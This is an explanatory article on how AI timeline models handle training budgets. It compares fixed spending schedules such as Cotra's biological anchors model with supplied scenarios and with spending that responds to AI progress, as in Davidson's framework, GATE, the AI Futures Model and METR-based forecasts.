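# Exogenous and endogenous AI spending in timeline models

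## What a training budget does in a timeline model

AI timeline models are quantitative forecasts of when artificial intelligence will become capable enough to transform the world economy. Forecasters define this threshold differently. In her influential 2020 "biological anchors" report, Ajeya Cotra asked when a developer could afford to train an AI whose effects would rival the Industrial Revolution's. Tom Davidson, who extended her method in 2023, asked when AI could readily do nearly all cognitive work as well as a human professional. Both treat computation as the main constraint on progress, so forecasts like theirs need a projection of spending on it. The forecaster can set spending in advance (exogenous spending) or have the model calculate it from what AI can do, what it earns or how much it adds to the economy (endogenous spending).

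In a timeline model, the training budget is the money that pays for the computation in the largest AI training run at each date. An AI model starts out as a very large set of adjustable numbers, and training adjusts them, using enormous amounts of data, until the model does its tasks well. Engineers measure this computation in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer. Running the finished model also takes computation with every use, but the developer only has to train it once and can then copy it at will. Timeline models therefore track the largest training run, since it roughly limits what the best AI can do at that date.

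Forecasters favor computation over other inputs, such as data and algorithms, partly because experiments have found that AI performance improves predictably as training computation grows, and partly because computation is easier to measure. The research group Epoch AI notes in a visual summary of Cotra's report that FLOP are easy to count, while data and algorithms lack a standard unit.

### From dollars to effective compute

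Better algorithms get more out of each operation, so a raw count of FLOP understates progress. Forecasters correct for this with effective compute, which is training computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms relative to a base year. If algorithms in 2025 need a tenth of the computation that 2020 algorithms needed for the same result, one FLOP in 2025 counts as ten. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, splits the effective compute of the largest run into three factors:

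effective compute = algorithm efficiency × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

Dollars times FLOP per dollar gives FLOP, and FLOP times algorithm efficiency gives effective FLOP. This is true by definition, so a model's empirical claims are all about how the three factors change.

*GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's economic model of AI automation, prices an Nvidia H100 chip at about $30,000. The chip performs roughly 10^15 operations a second, or 3 × 10^22 a year, which is about 10^18 FLOP a year per dollar of purchase price. A large training cluster gets less compute per dollar because it also needs cooling, power, fast connections between chips and specialized staff. Better algorithms raise the value of every chip already installed, while better chip designs help only those who buy new chips.

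Because the three factors multiply, their growth rates add. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and differentiating that sum over time gives

g(effective compute) = g(algorithm efficiency) + g(FLOP per dollar) + g(dollars spent)

where g is the continuous growth rate, the natural logarithm of the yearly multiple. Recent figures show how this works. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, training costs are rising 3.5-fold a year and the performance that a dollar buys is rising 1.49-fold. The continuous rates are ln 3.5 = 1.25 and ln 1.49 = 0.40. They sum to 1.65, and e^1.65 is about 5.2. Epoch AI's separate estimate for the growth of training computation is fivefold a year, so the pieces fit reasonably well, even though the estimates cover somewhat different periods. For algorithms, Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* gives an Epoch AI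 estimate of threefold a year, a continuous rate of 1.10. The total is then 2.75, which means that effective compute grows nearly 16-fold a year. Dollars supply 1.25 of the 2.75, more than either of the other factors.

Unlike continuous growth rates, ordinary percentage increases cannot be added. If training costs rise 250% and chips improve 49%, adding the two gives 299%, or a fourfold increase, but the true increase is 5.2-fold (3.5 × 1.49). Davidson's own summary wrongly equates growth of "3X per year" with a rate of 72%. Tripling every year is a continuous rate of 110%, while 72% is roughly a doubling.

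### From effective compute to a date

To get a date, the forecaster assumes a requirement: the amount of effective compute that would suffice to train the AI in question. The forecast is the year in which the projected largest run reaches it. With steady growth the arithmetic takes one line:

years to wait = ln(requirement ÷ today's largest run) ÷ g(effective compute)

If the requirement is 100,000 times today's largest run, a figure chosen only for illustration, its logarithm is 11.5, and at the growth rate of 2.75 the wait is 4.2 years. If the training budget stays fixed and nothing else changes, growth falls to 1.50 and the wait rises to 7.7 years. In the faster case, the budget grows 3.5-fold a year and is about 190 times as large after 4.2 years, so a run that costs $1 billion at the start is followed by one that costs $190 billion. A spending assumption therefore implies an answer to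 whether anyone would pay that much, even if the forecaster doesn't think of it that way.

Davidson's forum post *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* shows the same calculation as two lines. The FLOP needed to train the target AI fall as algorithms improve, the FLOP used in the largest training run rise, and the lines cross at the forecast date. The two presentations are equivalent as long as the forecaster counts algorithmic progress only once.

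In practice, nobody knows how much compute is required. Cotra's candidate estimates, as Epoch AI summarizes them, have medians from about 10^28 FLOP (the computation a human brain performs while growing up) to about 10^41 FLOP (all the computation in the nervous systems that evolution produced on the way to humans). She therefore used a probability distribution over the requirement, which gives a probability for each year that the largest affordable training run is big enough. If spending grows faster, the model reaches each probability earlier.

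Errors in the growth rates can move the date a long way. Astral Codex Ten recounts a 2025 review by John Crox, who compared Cotra's and Davidson's assumptions with Epoch AI's data. The two forecasters had expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but the growth rate in the data was 10.7-fold. (This is below the 16-fold figure above because Crox used slower growth in raw computation.) Cotra's forecast required growth of around twelve orders of magnitude (factors of ten), which by the formula above takes about 22 years at the slower rate and 12 at the faster one. Crox's full recalculation of Davidson's model moved its date for human-level AI from 2043 to 2030. Most of the error was in the rate of algorithmic progress, which the forecasters had expected to be 30% a year but was about 200% in the data. Their estimates of willingness to spend were fairly close. So although the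 training budget is a large term in these models, a forecaster can get it about right and still get the date wrong by a decade.

### Exogenous and endogenous spending

The terms "exogenous" and "endogenous" come from economics. Exogenous variables enter a model from outside, while endogenous variables are those "that the model explains" (Macmillan's textbook figure *How Models Work*). *Economic Models*, Ouliaris's introduction for the International Monetary Fund, lists the weather, tax rates and government spending as typical exogenous variables.

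In a simple model of the apple market, a late frost kills blossom, the harvest shrinks, and the price rises until buyers want no more apples than growers have to sell. The frost is exogenous because the price of apples doesn't affect the weather. The price is endogenous because the model calculates it from supply and demand. Which label applies depends on the model. Household income, for example, is exogenous in the apple model, where it is just one influence on demand, but endogenous in a model of the whole economy.

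With an exogenous training budget, the forecaster enters a figure for each year, and nothing that happens in the simulation changes it. The next year's budget is the same whether the simulated AI doubles world output or has no customers. An endogenous budget depends on the simulation's earlier results. A bigger training run produces more capable AI, which raises revenue, output or investors' interest, and the extra money pays for a still bigger run. Weak results can also shrink later budgets, if the modeler allows it.

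Modelers have treated spending in five main ways:

- A fixed schedule: the forecaster writes down a budget for every future year, as Cotra did in the biological anchors model.
- A supplied scenario: the forecaster, or whoever runs the model, feeds in several possible spending paths and compares the dates that follow.
- A jump at a capability threshold: spending grows at one pace until AI can do a set share of the economy's work, and faster after that, as in Davidson's Full Takeoff Model.
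- A share of a growing economy: the budget is a fraction of national or world output, so it rises when AI enlarges that output.
- An optimal choice: the modeler solves for the investment path that best serves a stated goal, as in GATE, where an imaginary planner maximizes the value of consumption over time.

Fixed schedules and supplied scenarios are exogenous, and the other three treatments are endogenous. However, a budget of 1% of output is effectively a fixed schedule if the forecaster takes the path of output from an outside projection that ignores AI. A model can also combine treatments. Davidson's model uses both a capability threshold and a share of a growing economy. According to the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, it is an endogenous growth model in which labor and general productivity still follow paths set from outside. Readers therefore can't infer much about a model's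 training budget from the fact that the model as a whole is called "endogenous".

"Endogenous" means only that spending responds to something inside the model, and the modelled response may be unrealistic. Davidson lists among his model's limitations that it leaves out investors' incentives and relies on "hacky assumptions" about how investment changes once the world notices AI's potential. The planner in GATE does have an incentive, the welfare of a representative consumer, and in the basic version it foresees the future perfectly. No actual company or government invests this way, but Epoch AI's researchers chose this setup to avoid arbitrary assumptions about how AI markets work.

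An exogenous spending path can be accurate, as Cotra's roughly was in the early 2020s. But a few years of accuracy during a boom is weak evidence that such a path will stay accurate if returns on AI disappoint investors or AI begins to speed up the economy. Fixed and responsive paths diverge most in those cases.

### Training budgets, capital expenditure and total computation

"AI spending" can refer to amounts of very different size. The training budget covers one run. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computation for research and development in 2024. Only about $500 million of that, or 10%, went to the final training runs for all the models it released. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and other research. The share spent on final runs was similar at the Chinese company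 Z.ai (12%) and larger at its rival MiniMax (23%).

A developer's total bill for computation is much larger still, because it includes serving customers. OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion for 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computation and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

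Capital expenditure is spending on long-lived assets such as chips and data centers, and much of it comes from cloud companies that rent the machines out. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts AI capital expenditure at close to $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of gross world product (the value of everything the world produces in a year). Adding this sum to the developers' bills would count some of the same money twice, because the rent developers pay helps the cloud companies recover what they spent.

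Total AI computation is the capacity of all the AI chips in operation. Chip makers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, though not all of them were running yet. Epoch AI's best guess is that the five best-equipped developers together used less than half of the capacity in operation. Other users run smaller or openly available language models, image and video generators, and the systems that choose posts and advertisements on social media.

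Davidson connects the single run to the total with a second identity, in which spending on the largest run equals worldwide spending on AI computation times the fraction that goes to that run. Growth rates add here too, so a training budget can grow faster than worldwide spending until the fraction can rise no further. Epoch AI's current figures show a gap of this kind, with training computation growing fivefold a year and the computing power of newly sold chips growing 2.5-fold. Epoch AI illustrates this limit with two developers that start with 20% of the world's AI computation and whose computation grows a third faster than the world total. Within five years they hold about 80%. For them to keep quadrupling their computation each year after that, the industry would have to more than double its capital expenditure annually.

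Training compute can also fall while spending on data centers continues. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, and Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)* points out that data center construction continued.

Confusing these quantities can invalidate a comparison between a model and the data. Davidson caps the largest training run at about 1% of world output, or around $1 trillion, which is some 2,000 times what OpenAI spent on all its final training runs in 2024. Training budgets are therefore far below his cap, even though capital expenditure on AI is already near 1% of world output. Investment in GATE builds a stock of computation that the planner then divides between training and running AI, so the matching figure is capital expenditure rather than the cost of a single run.

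## The fixed spending schedule of the biological anchors model

Cotra's biological anchors model uses four numbers to set a training budget for every year from 2025 to 2100. The largest training run costs $1 billion (in 2020 dollars) in 2025. The cost then doubles about every two years until it reaches 1% of the GDP of the largest national economy. Cotra assumes that this economy grows 3% a year, so the budget also grows 3% a year after it reaches that ceiling. According to Epoch AI, she started the schedule in 2025 because she expected spending to grow rapidly before then and more slowly afterward.

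Cotra (2020) didn't claim much precision for these numbers. She calls the report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (TAI stands for transformative AI), a work in progress. In *Draft report on AI timelines*, the forum post announcing it, she warned that her estimates were "very much in flux" and that she hadn't pinned down many of the inputs.

### From $1 billion to the ceiling

US GDP was about $21 trillion in 2020. At 3% growth, 1% of it comes to $243 billion in 2025, so the budget starts out at less than half a percent of its ceiling. If the ceiling is sharp, the budget t years after 2025 is the smaller of two amounts:

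budget(t) = min($1 billion × 2^(t/2), $243 billion × 1.03^t)

The two amounts are equal when

t = ln(243) ÷ (½ ln 2 − ln 1.03) = 5.49 ÷ 0.317 = 17.3 years

The budget therefore reaches the ceiling in 2042, at about $406 billion. Its growth then drops from 41% to 3% a year, and nearly all further growth in the largest training run has to come from cheaper chips and better algorithms.

| Year | Ceiling (1% of US GDP) | Budget if it doubles every 2 years | Budget if it doubles every 2.5 years |
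|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $243 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| 2030 | $282 billion | $5.7 billion | $4 billion |
| 2035 | $327 billion | $32 billion | $16 billion |
| 2040 | $379 billion | $181 billion | $64 billion |
| 2045 | $440 billion | $440 billion | $256 billion |
| 2050 | $510 billion | $510 billion | $510 billion |

Cotra's own spending curve slows gradually. Rose Hadshar explains in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* that the doubling time lengthens as spending approaches the ceiling. The budget is therefore somewhat lower around 2040 than it would be with an abrupt slowdown, and it reaches the ceiling later. Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organization where Cotra worked, describes Cotra's budget as slowing to 3% growth at about $200 billion, roughly 1% of US GDP in 2020.

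The last column of the table is there because 2.5 years also circulates as Cotra's doubling time. Hadshar lists it as the model's input, and Cotra, who reviewed the comparison, confirmed that it made sense to apply it from 2025 onwards. The text of her report has two years, which she got by assuming $1 billion in 2025 and $100 billion in 2040. A hundredfold rise is 6.64 doublings, and 15 years divided by 6.64 is 2.26 years. Two and 2.5 are thus about equally good roundings of the same estimate, and the longer figure also makes some allowance for the slowdown near the ceiling. (It is easy to mix up with another of her inputs, since she has FLOP per dollar doubling every 2.5 years as well.)

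The discrepancy has a modest effect. A doubling time of 2.5 years delays the ceiling by about five years, to 2047, but in 2040 the two budgets differ by a factor of only 2.8. On Cotra's assumptions about chips and algorithms, progress in both would make up that difference in little more than a year.

### Why Cotra chose these numbers

To estimate spending in 2025, Cotra started from AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for playing the video game StarCraft II, which had cost about $1 million to train. She guessed that companies had already done unpublished runs at two to eight times that cost. Budgets seemed to be doubling about every six months, which would take them from $1 million to $1 billion in five years. She also thought several companies would pay a few hundred million dollars for a run based on promising research, even if it had brought in little revenue.

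Cotra estimated how much money a company could raise for an AI project in 2040. At the end of 2019, Microsoft and Alphabet each had more than $100 billion in cash, and Facebook and Amazon each had more than $50 billion. Large tech companies' market values were around ten times their cash, or close to $1 trillion. Cotra thought such a company might borrow 10% to 50% of its market value for the project, which would add $100 billion to $500 billion. She concluded that a project could spend hundreds of billions of dollars by 2040.

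Cotra guessed that salaries, data and smaller experiments would make a whole project two to ten times as expensive as its final training run, and she settled on $100 billion for the final run. Her range looks low next to Denain and Wu's estimate that final runs took only a tenth of OpenAI's computing budget for research and development in 2024, a budget that excludes salaries. At that ratio, a project with a $100 billion final run would cost at least $1 trillion.

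Cotra based the spending ceiling on government megaprojects. As Hadshar quotes her, she put the Manhattan Project at about 1.7% of one year's US GDP, spread over five years, or roughly 0.3% a year. The Apollo moon program cost about 3.6% of a year's GDP over its four peak years, or roughly 0.9% a year. Cotra reasoned that transformative AI would be worth more than either project, so she allowed 1% of GDP a year for five years. If the final training run takes a fifth of the total, it costs 1% of one year's GDP. Relative to the economy, the whole project would be about three times the size of the Manhattan Project and 1.4 times the size of Apollo.

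Governments could pay for both precedents out of taxes, while Cotra's path to 2040 relies on companies persuading investors to fund it. Lennart Heim, who led work on compute governance at the Centre for the Governance of AI, told Fortune (2024) that AI would have to be quite capable before anyone put 1% of GDP into one training run. Heim had also warned that the hardware cost of a new frontier model could in theory exceed US GDP around the mid-2030s, so a long-range schedule does need a ceiling.

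### A judgment about payoff, with no feedback

Cotra's equations don't include Heim's condition, though she did consider payoff when she estimated how much a company would spend after 2025. She assumed that a transformative model was in prospect and called this "an enormous incentive". She also expected AI companies to become a larger part of the economy if progress continued, which would let them borrow more. Both judgments helped her choose the figure of $100 billion for 2040, but they had no further role.

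The model uses each year's budget to calculate the probability that the largest run is big enough to train transformative AI, but the result never affects the next year's budget. The 2035 run costs $32 billion no matter how capable or profitable the AI of 2034 was.

This is less of a defect than it sounds, because Cotra was forecasting when transformative AI would arrive. In a 2021 interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan, she explained that she uses the date when the computation becomes affordable as a proxy for that arrival. Any effect transformative AI has on investment comes too late to change that date. The model's more important omission is the effect of weaker AI beforehand, which would raise the spending ceiling through the money it earns, the investors it attracts and any economic growth it causes. The compute requirement is also much more uncertain than spending. Cotra told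 Filan that her estimates of it span about 22 orders of magnitude, whereas the entire rise in spending from $1 billion to $406 billion spans 2.6.

Cotra uses the same spending schedule for all six of her hypotheses about how much compute it would take to train transformative AI. Epoch AI reports that she gives 5% of the weight to the lifetime anchor (median about 10^28 FLOP), 10% to the evolution anchor (about 10^41), 65% in total to three hypotheses based on the processing power of the brain (about 10^32 to 10^37), and 10% to one based on the size of the human genome. She keeps the last 10% for the possibility that all six are far too low. She varied algorithmic progress between hypotheses, because better algorithms probably have less room to reduce a requirement that is already small. She could have adjusted spending in a similar way.

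Under Cotra's own estimates, fixing the spending schedule might matter. She put the 2020 price of computation at 10^17 FLOP per dollar, which becomes 4 × 10^17 by 2025, so $1 billion buys 4 × 10^26 FLOP. Algorithms improve about fourfold over those five years, which makes the 2025 run equivalent to 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP in 2020 terms, about a sixth of the lifetime anchor's median. If that anchor were right, investors in 2025 would see that AI was close to transforming the economy, and they would probably increase their spending by much more than 41% a year.

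Suppose instead that the evolution anchor is right. The $406 billion run of 2042 would be more than six orders of magnitude too small, even after two decades of algorithmic progress. By then investors would have paid for 17 years of increasingly large runs without getting transformative AI. They might continue if the weaker systems were profitable, but there is little reason to expect them to spend exactly as much as they would if transformative AI were close.

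In 2025 nobody knows which hypothesis is true, so it is reasonable to use the same budgets under all of them for the first few years. As results come in, spending under the different hypotheses should diverge. A fixed schedule doesn't allow for this, so Cotra's distribution of arrival dates is probably too narrow. Spending grows too slowly if transformative AI is easy to build and too fast if it's hard.

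### The 2020 exchange about what a firm would pay

In a 2020 forum thread, soon after Cotra released the draft, a commenter questioned why she had tied the spending ceiling to one country's GDP. The commenter argued that multinational companies might well pay for the training run, and that their fortunes depend more on the world economy. The commenter expected this change to raise the ceiling about fourfold, which means four more years of fast growth if spending doubles every two years. Cotra answered that she had considered using gross world product but would have wanted a smaller percentage of it, because she expected weaker coordination across the world than within something the size of a nation. She added that national GDP had more precedents to compare with.

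She added that someone could work out a firm's willingness to spend in much more detail. The modeler would estimate the surplus that a transformative model creates for the world, the part of it that the firm keeps as profit, and how large the leading AI firm becomes over time. From these the modeler could work back to what a rational firm should invest. With a chance of failure included, the simplest version is:

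justified budget = probability of success × share of surplus captured × surplus

Cotra's definition of transformative AI gives a rough size for the surplus. She told Filan that it would make the world economy double every 2.5 years instead of every 25. In a $100 trillion economy, that means about $29 trillion of extra output in the first year. A firm that kept 1% of this as profit would make $290 billion that year, more than the 2025 ceiling of $243 billion. If the run had a one in ten chance of working, the expected first-year profit would be $29 billion, and the firm would need several years of profit to justify spending up to the ceiling. Whether that spending is justified therefore depends heavily on the chance of success and the share captured, which are both very hard to estimate in advance.

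Cotra also suggested that the modeler could base the leading firm's size on its profits from smaller models, which would have made the training budget endogenous.

The commenter liked the idea but thought the funding could easily be "irrational". For example, Microsoft made one of its owners very rich, and he spent a large part of the money on global development, which a forecast based on Microsoft's profits would not have included. If the money for transformative AI came from a budget for altruism or exploration, investment could exceed what expected profit would justify. Cotra agreed that spending might be irrational but thought underspending was more likely, because transformative AI could be more profitable than anything before it and companies might be unable to raise as much capital as those profits would justify.

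The arithmetic supports Cotra when a training run is likely to succeed, because even a tiny share of the surplus would then justify spending more than most companies can raise. When success is unlikely, the justified budget is much smaller, and enthusiasts could more easily exceed it.

### Tournament forecasts and later spending

Two years later, a group of superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) predicted much lower spending. The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, 80 of them superforecasters. About 30 of the superforecasters estimated the computing cost of the largest AI experiment. Their median was $35 million by the end of 2024, and Hadshar calculates from their answers for 2024 and 2050 that they expected spending to double every 8.4 years. At that rate, spending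 would reach roughly $300 million in 2050, compared with $510 billion in Cotra's schedule.

Many forecasters took current costs and applied a modest multiplier, while Cotra worked backwards from what companies and governments could afford. Forecasters who expected low spending argued that training costs had been stuck at around $10 million for years, that tech companies were cutting costs, and that language models were running short of data. Others raised feedbacks that Cotra had left out, arguing that the growing value AI created would fund larger training runs, or that AI's effect on the economy could raise the spending ceiling arbitrarily high.

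Hadshar then put the superforecasters' medians into Cotra's model. The probability that enough computation would be affordable by 2050 fell from about 46% to 20%, and the median date for transformative AI moved from 2050 to around 2090. Spending was not the only input that changed, since she also used the superforecasters' slower decline in chip prices and faster algorithmic progress, but she found that the doubling time of spending was the biggest single reason for the difference. The 2090 date is the model's output, not the superforecasters' own forecast. They gave transformative AI a 3.75% chance by 2070, compared with about 35% in Cotra's model with their inputs.

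The superforecasters' spending forecast proved too low almost immediately. By 2023, the cost of training GPT-4, which Epoch AI estimates at about $50 million, had already passed their figure for the end of 2024. Such estimates are approximate, since Epoch AI's *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* prices final runs in two ways, by the hardware and energy they use up or by what the chips would cost to rent. But the superforecasters' figure of $300 million for 2050 is too low under either method, as Denain and Wu's figure for all of OpenAI's final runs in 2024 is already $500 million. The same figure suggests that Cotra's forecast of $1 billion for a single run in 2025 was about right, if perhaps a little high.

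Cotra had become less confident about that number. In August 2022, after a fall in tech stocks, she wrote that a billion-dollar run by 2025 seemed "a little less likely" than before. But in the same update she moved her median for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040. One of several reasons was that she had underestimated FLOP per dollar by a factor of nearly ten. She had used an outdated chip, rental prices that large companies don't pay, and too low a figure for how much of a chip's capacity developers use. A tenfold increase in FLOP per dollar enlarges the largest run as much as a tenfold increase in the budget, which takes more than six years on her schedule.

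Another reason was that Cotra now thought profitable AI products would probably draw more investment into chip and software research than past trends implied. She credited Carl Shulman with raising the idea of this feedback and Davidson with working it out. Davidson later built several such feedbacks into his own model, which gives a median of 2043, compared with 2053 for hers.

According to Astral Codex Ten, Crox found Cotra's spending estimates fairly close, based on data from 2020 to 2025 and companies' plans for the next few years. This is mostly a test of the steep rise before 2025. The slowdown Cotra expected after 2025 is not visible so far. Epoch AI estimates that training costs grow 3.5-fold a year, doubling every six or seven months, though much of its data is from before 2025. If the budget kept growing at that rate from $1 billion in 2025, it would reach Cotra's ceiling in 2029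 instead of 2042.

*What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) reports that the five largest US technology companies spent $380 billion on capital expenditure in 2025, with forecasts of roughly double that for 2026. Most of this money pays for things other than training runs, but Cotra's schedule allows only $1.4 billion for the largest run of 2026, about 0.2% of the five companies' forecast capital expenditure for that year.

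## Spending paths supplied as scenarios

Cotra offered her schedule as a forecast of roughly what developers would spend. A modeler can also supply a spending path as a condition. The result then has the form "if compute grows like this, that capability arrives then", and it can be right even if nobody spends the money. Both kinds of path are exogenous, and the arithmetic that turns them into dates can be identical, but different evidence would show them to be wrong. If the largest training run of 2030 costs $50 billion, Cotra's figure of $5.7 billion was a bad forecast. A conditional result based on $5.7 billion would be irrelevant, but it could still be correct about how compute leads to capability.

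Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* examines a single scenario in which current scaling trends persist until 2030, including how much economic value AI would have to be expected to create to justify the investment. Epoch AI's projection of how many large models developers will train uses three scenarios (conservative, median and aggressive), which differ partly in how much money goes into the largest training run.

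To get a forecast from conditional results, someone has to say how likely each path is:

P(arrival by year T) = sum over paths of P(path) × P(arrival by T, given the path)

Suppose a fast and a slow spending path are equally likely, and the chance of arrival by 2035 is 80% on the fast path and 40% on the slow one. The forecast is then 60%. But if investors respond to what AI can do, a world in which they funded the fast path is probably one in which AI was already impressive. The chance of arrival by 2035 in that world is therefore higher than the 80% the model gives when a user supplies the fast path as an input.

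A supplied spending path can include a slowdown. Epoch AI expects compute growth to slow soon, partly because larger projects take longer to complete and partly because investors facing uncertain returns scale up in steps, checking how products sell before they commit more. A modeler who adds a slowdown to reflect this caution has considered how revenue affects investment, but the slowdown is still fixed in advance, like Cotra's schedule.

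### The AI Futures Model

The *AI Futures Model* (2025) is the most detailed current model with a supplied compute path. It was built by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the scenario "AI 2027", and predicts when AI will automate AI research. The model takes two inputs as supplied time series, the leading developer's compute and the size of its human workforce. Because the first input is compute rather than dollars, each year's figure combines an assumption about spending with one about chip prices.

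Thomas Kwa of METR, a research nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, set out the equations in the comments on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), a forum version of the announcement. Slightly simplified, the model works like this:

1. The developer's compute is split in fixed percentages between training, research experiments and running AI coders.
2. Training compute times software efficiency gives effective compute, which determines how many coding tasks AI can do and how good its "research taste" is, meaning its skill at choosing and interpreting experiments.
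3. Human and AI coders, together with the compute for experiments, determine how many experiments the developer gets through. Multiplying this by research taste gives research effort.
4. Research effort raises software efficiency S at the rate dS/dt = S^(1−β) × research effort, where a larger β means that improvements get harder to find more quickly.
5. Higher software efficiency raises effective compute, and the cycle repeats from step 2.

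Automated research is therefore endogenous, but investment is exogenous because nothing in the cycle changes the amount of compute in step 1. The model also leaves out AI's effects on chip research, chip production and the wider economy.

The authors expect the supplied inputs to grow more slowly in future, as developers run into limits on chip production, investment, recruiting and energy. Compute and labor both grow more slowly in the December 2025 version than in the group's previous model. This accounts for about one year of the roughly five-year delay in its date for a "superhuman coder". The largest part of the delay, about two years, came from smaller estimates of how much AI speeds up research before that point.

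In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), also by Kwa, compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and then slows. The yearly multiple falls linearly from 2 in 2030 to 1.25 in 2058, which Kwa chose to approximate the AI Futures Model's path after 2030. Compute therefore grows about 500-fold during the 2030s, compared with 14,000-fold if it kept growing 2.6-fold a year. The 2.6-fold rate is close to the current growth in the computing power of newly sold AI chips, which is 2.5-fold a year according to You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*.

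Because the path depends on the date and not on what AI can do, the model can predict a slower transition to superintelligence simply because AI arrives late. A commenter in the same forum thread noticed that a small change to a setting for how quickly coding ability improves lengthened the time from full automation of coding to superintelligence from 2.7 years to more than four. One of the modelers replied that compute growth was probably responsible, since a later start falls in years when compute grows more slowly. The modeler checked this by delaying full automation in two different ways, and the gap was the same in both runs (January 2040 to March 2044, and December 2039 to February 2044). The modeler added that another mechanism could contribute, but still thought compute growth mattered more. If spending could respond to AI progress, full automation of coding in 2040 would probably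 attract a great deal of money and speed up compute growth, which slows during those years in the supplied path.

The forecasters know about this gap and correct for it by hand. The model gave a 43% chance that superintelligence would follow full automation of coding within three years. In December, Eli Lifland raised this to 60%, largely because the model omits automated chip production and economic growth from AI. For AI Futures Project's August 2026 update, Brendan Halstead, one of the group's forecasters, gave each simulation a maximum time from automated coding to AI that outperforms top experts, drawn at random from two years, five years, ten years and no limit. These corrections are guesses about feedback and don't change the compute path in the simulations.

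### Forecasts that moved without a change in compute

The group has changed its forecasts a lot since December 2025 without changing the compute path. The table gives the median forecasts of Lifland and his colleague Daniel Kokotajlo for the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. These are their overall judgments, after adjusting the model's output.

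| Forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Compute path |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | New, with slower growth |
| April 2026 | Mid 2028 | Mid 2030 | Unchanged |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | Unchanged |

The reasons listed in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) mostly concern METR's measurements of the length of coding tasks AI can complete, which was rising faster than the group had expected. By the time of *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), the group had added two other ways of estimating how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs. One uses the speedup that AI gives programmers, and the other uses the leading AI company's revenue, which has grown tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities. The model can project revenue from capability, but it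 doesn't use that revenue to fund compute. Halstead noted in August that the group hadn't updated the inputs since December, even though he had become more optimistic about capital expenditure on AI. A higher spending path would presumably have brought the dates forward a little further.

The biggest change came in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all predict that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. This is roughly when a company would do better with only AI researchers than with the best human researchers and no AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. Their main evidence is a METR estimate of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, which they convert into a 1.7-fold acceleration. They kept the existing model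 and its parameter distributions and selected the simulations that match this figure, which give a median date of February 2027 for the Superhuman AI Researcher. Responsive spending could hardly change that date, because new data centers take too long to build.

### Task length under a compute slowdown

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) also supplies a compute path, but it assumes that AI can't speed up research by doing the researchers' work. It forecasts METR's time horizon, which is how long humans take to do the software tasks that AI can complete with a given reliability. At 50% reliability, the time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. OpenAI's compute for research and development, which includes training and experiments but not serving customers, also grew at a steady exponential rate.

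The model has two equations. In the first, task length H depends on effective compute, which is training compute C times algorithm efficiency A. In the second, algorithms improve at a rate that depends on the compute used for experiments, E:

H = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find, and λ measures how much additional experiments help. Dividing the second equation by A shows that the growth rate of algorithm efficiency is proportional to E^λ ÷ A^β. If experiment compute grows steadily, this ratio settles at a constant value, which requires β × g(A) = λ × g(E). Algorithms therefore end up improving at λ/β times the growth rate of experiment compute. If training and experiments take constant shares of the total, the growth of task length is

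g(H) = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g(total compute)

where γ is the percentage increase in task length from 1% more training compute. Since task length and compute both grew at constant rates, γ must have been constant too. If it stays that way, halving the growth of compute halves the growth of task length.

The second equation doesn't include researchers, so AI that does research as well as a human can't speed up algorithmic progress in the model. This rules out a "software-only singularity", where AI keeps improving itself at an accelerating rate without more compute. The paper states that its forecasts hold only while compute remains the main bottleneck in research. When human researchers are added as an input in an appendix, halving compute growth slows the growth of task length by about 45% instead of 50%. But that calculation uses the growth of OpenAI's staff, and a sudden supply of AI researchers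 would be a much bigger change.

Whitfill and his coauthors tested whether γ is constant using the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 model families. The models within each family differ in training compute but share nearly the same algorithms. Across 30 data points, a single slope explained 91% of the variation in task length that remained after allowing for differences between families and benchmarks. This rose to 95% after correcting for how efficiently developers had divided compute between model size and data. The slope was 0.454, so a model trained with ten times the compute can do tasks about 2.8 times as long. The gains level off somewhat for the largest models, and the researchers don't treat the result as decisive.

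The test covers only the link from training compute to task length. The forecast also depends heavily on an assumed link from experiments to better algorithms. The paper's estimates imply that algorithms improve about 3.5-fold a year (95% confidence interval about 2- to 37-fold). With the slope of 0.454 and task length doubling every seven months, algorithms supply nearly half of the growth in effective compute. If they kept improving at that pace regardless of compute, halving compute growth would slow the growth of task length by only about a quarter.

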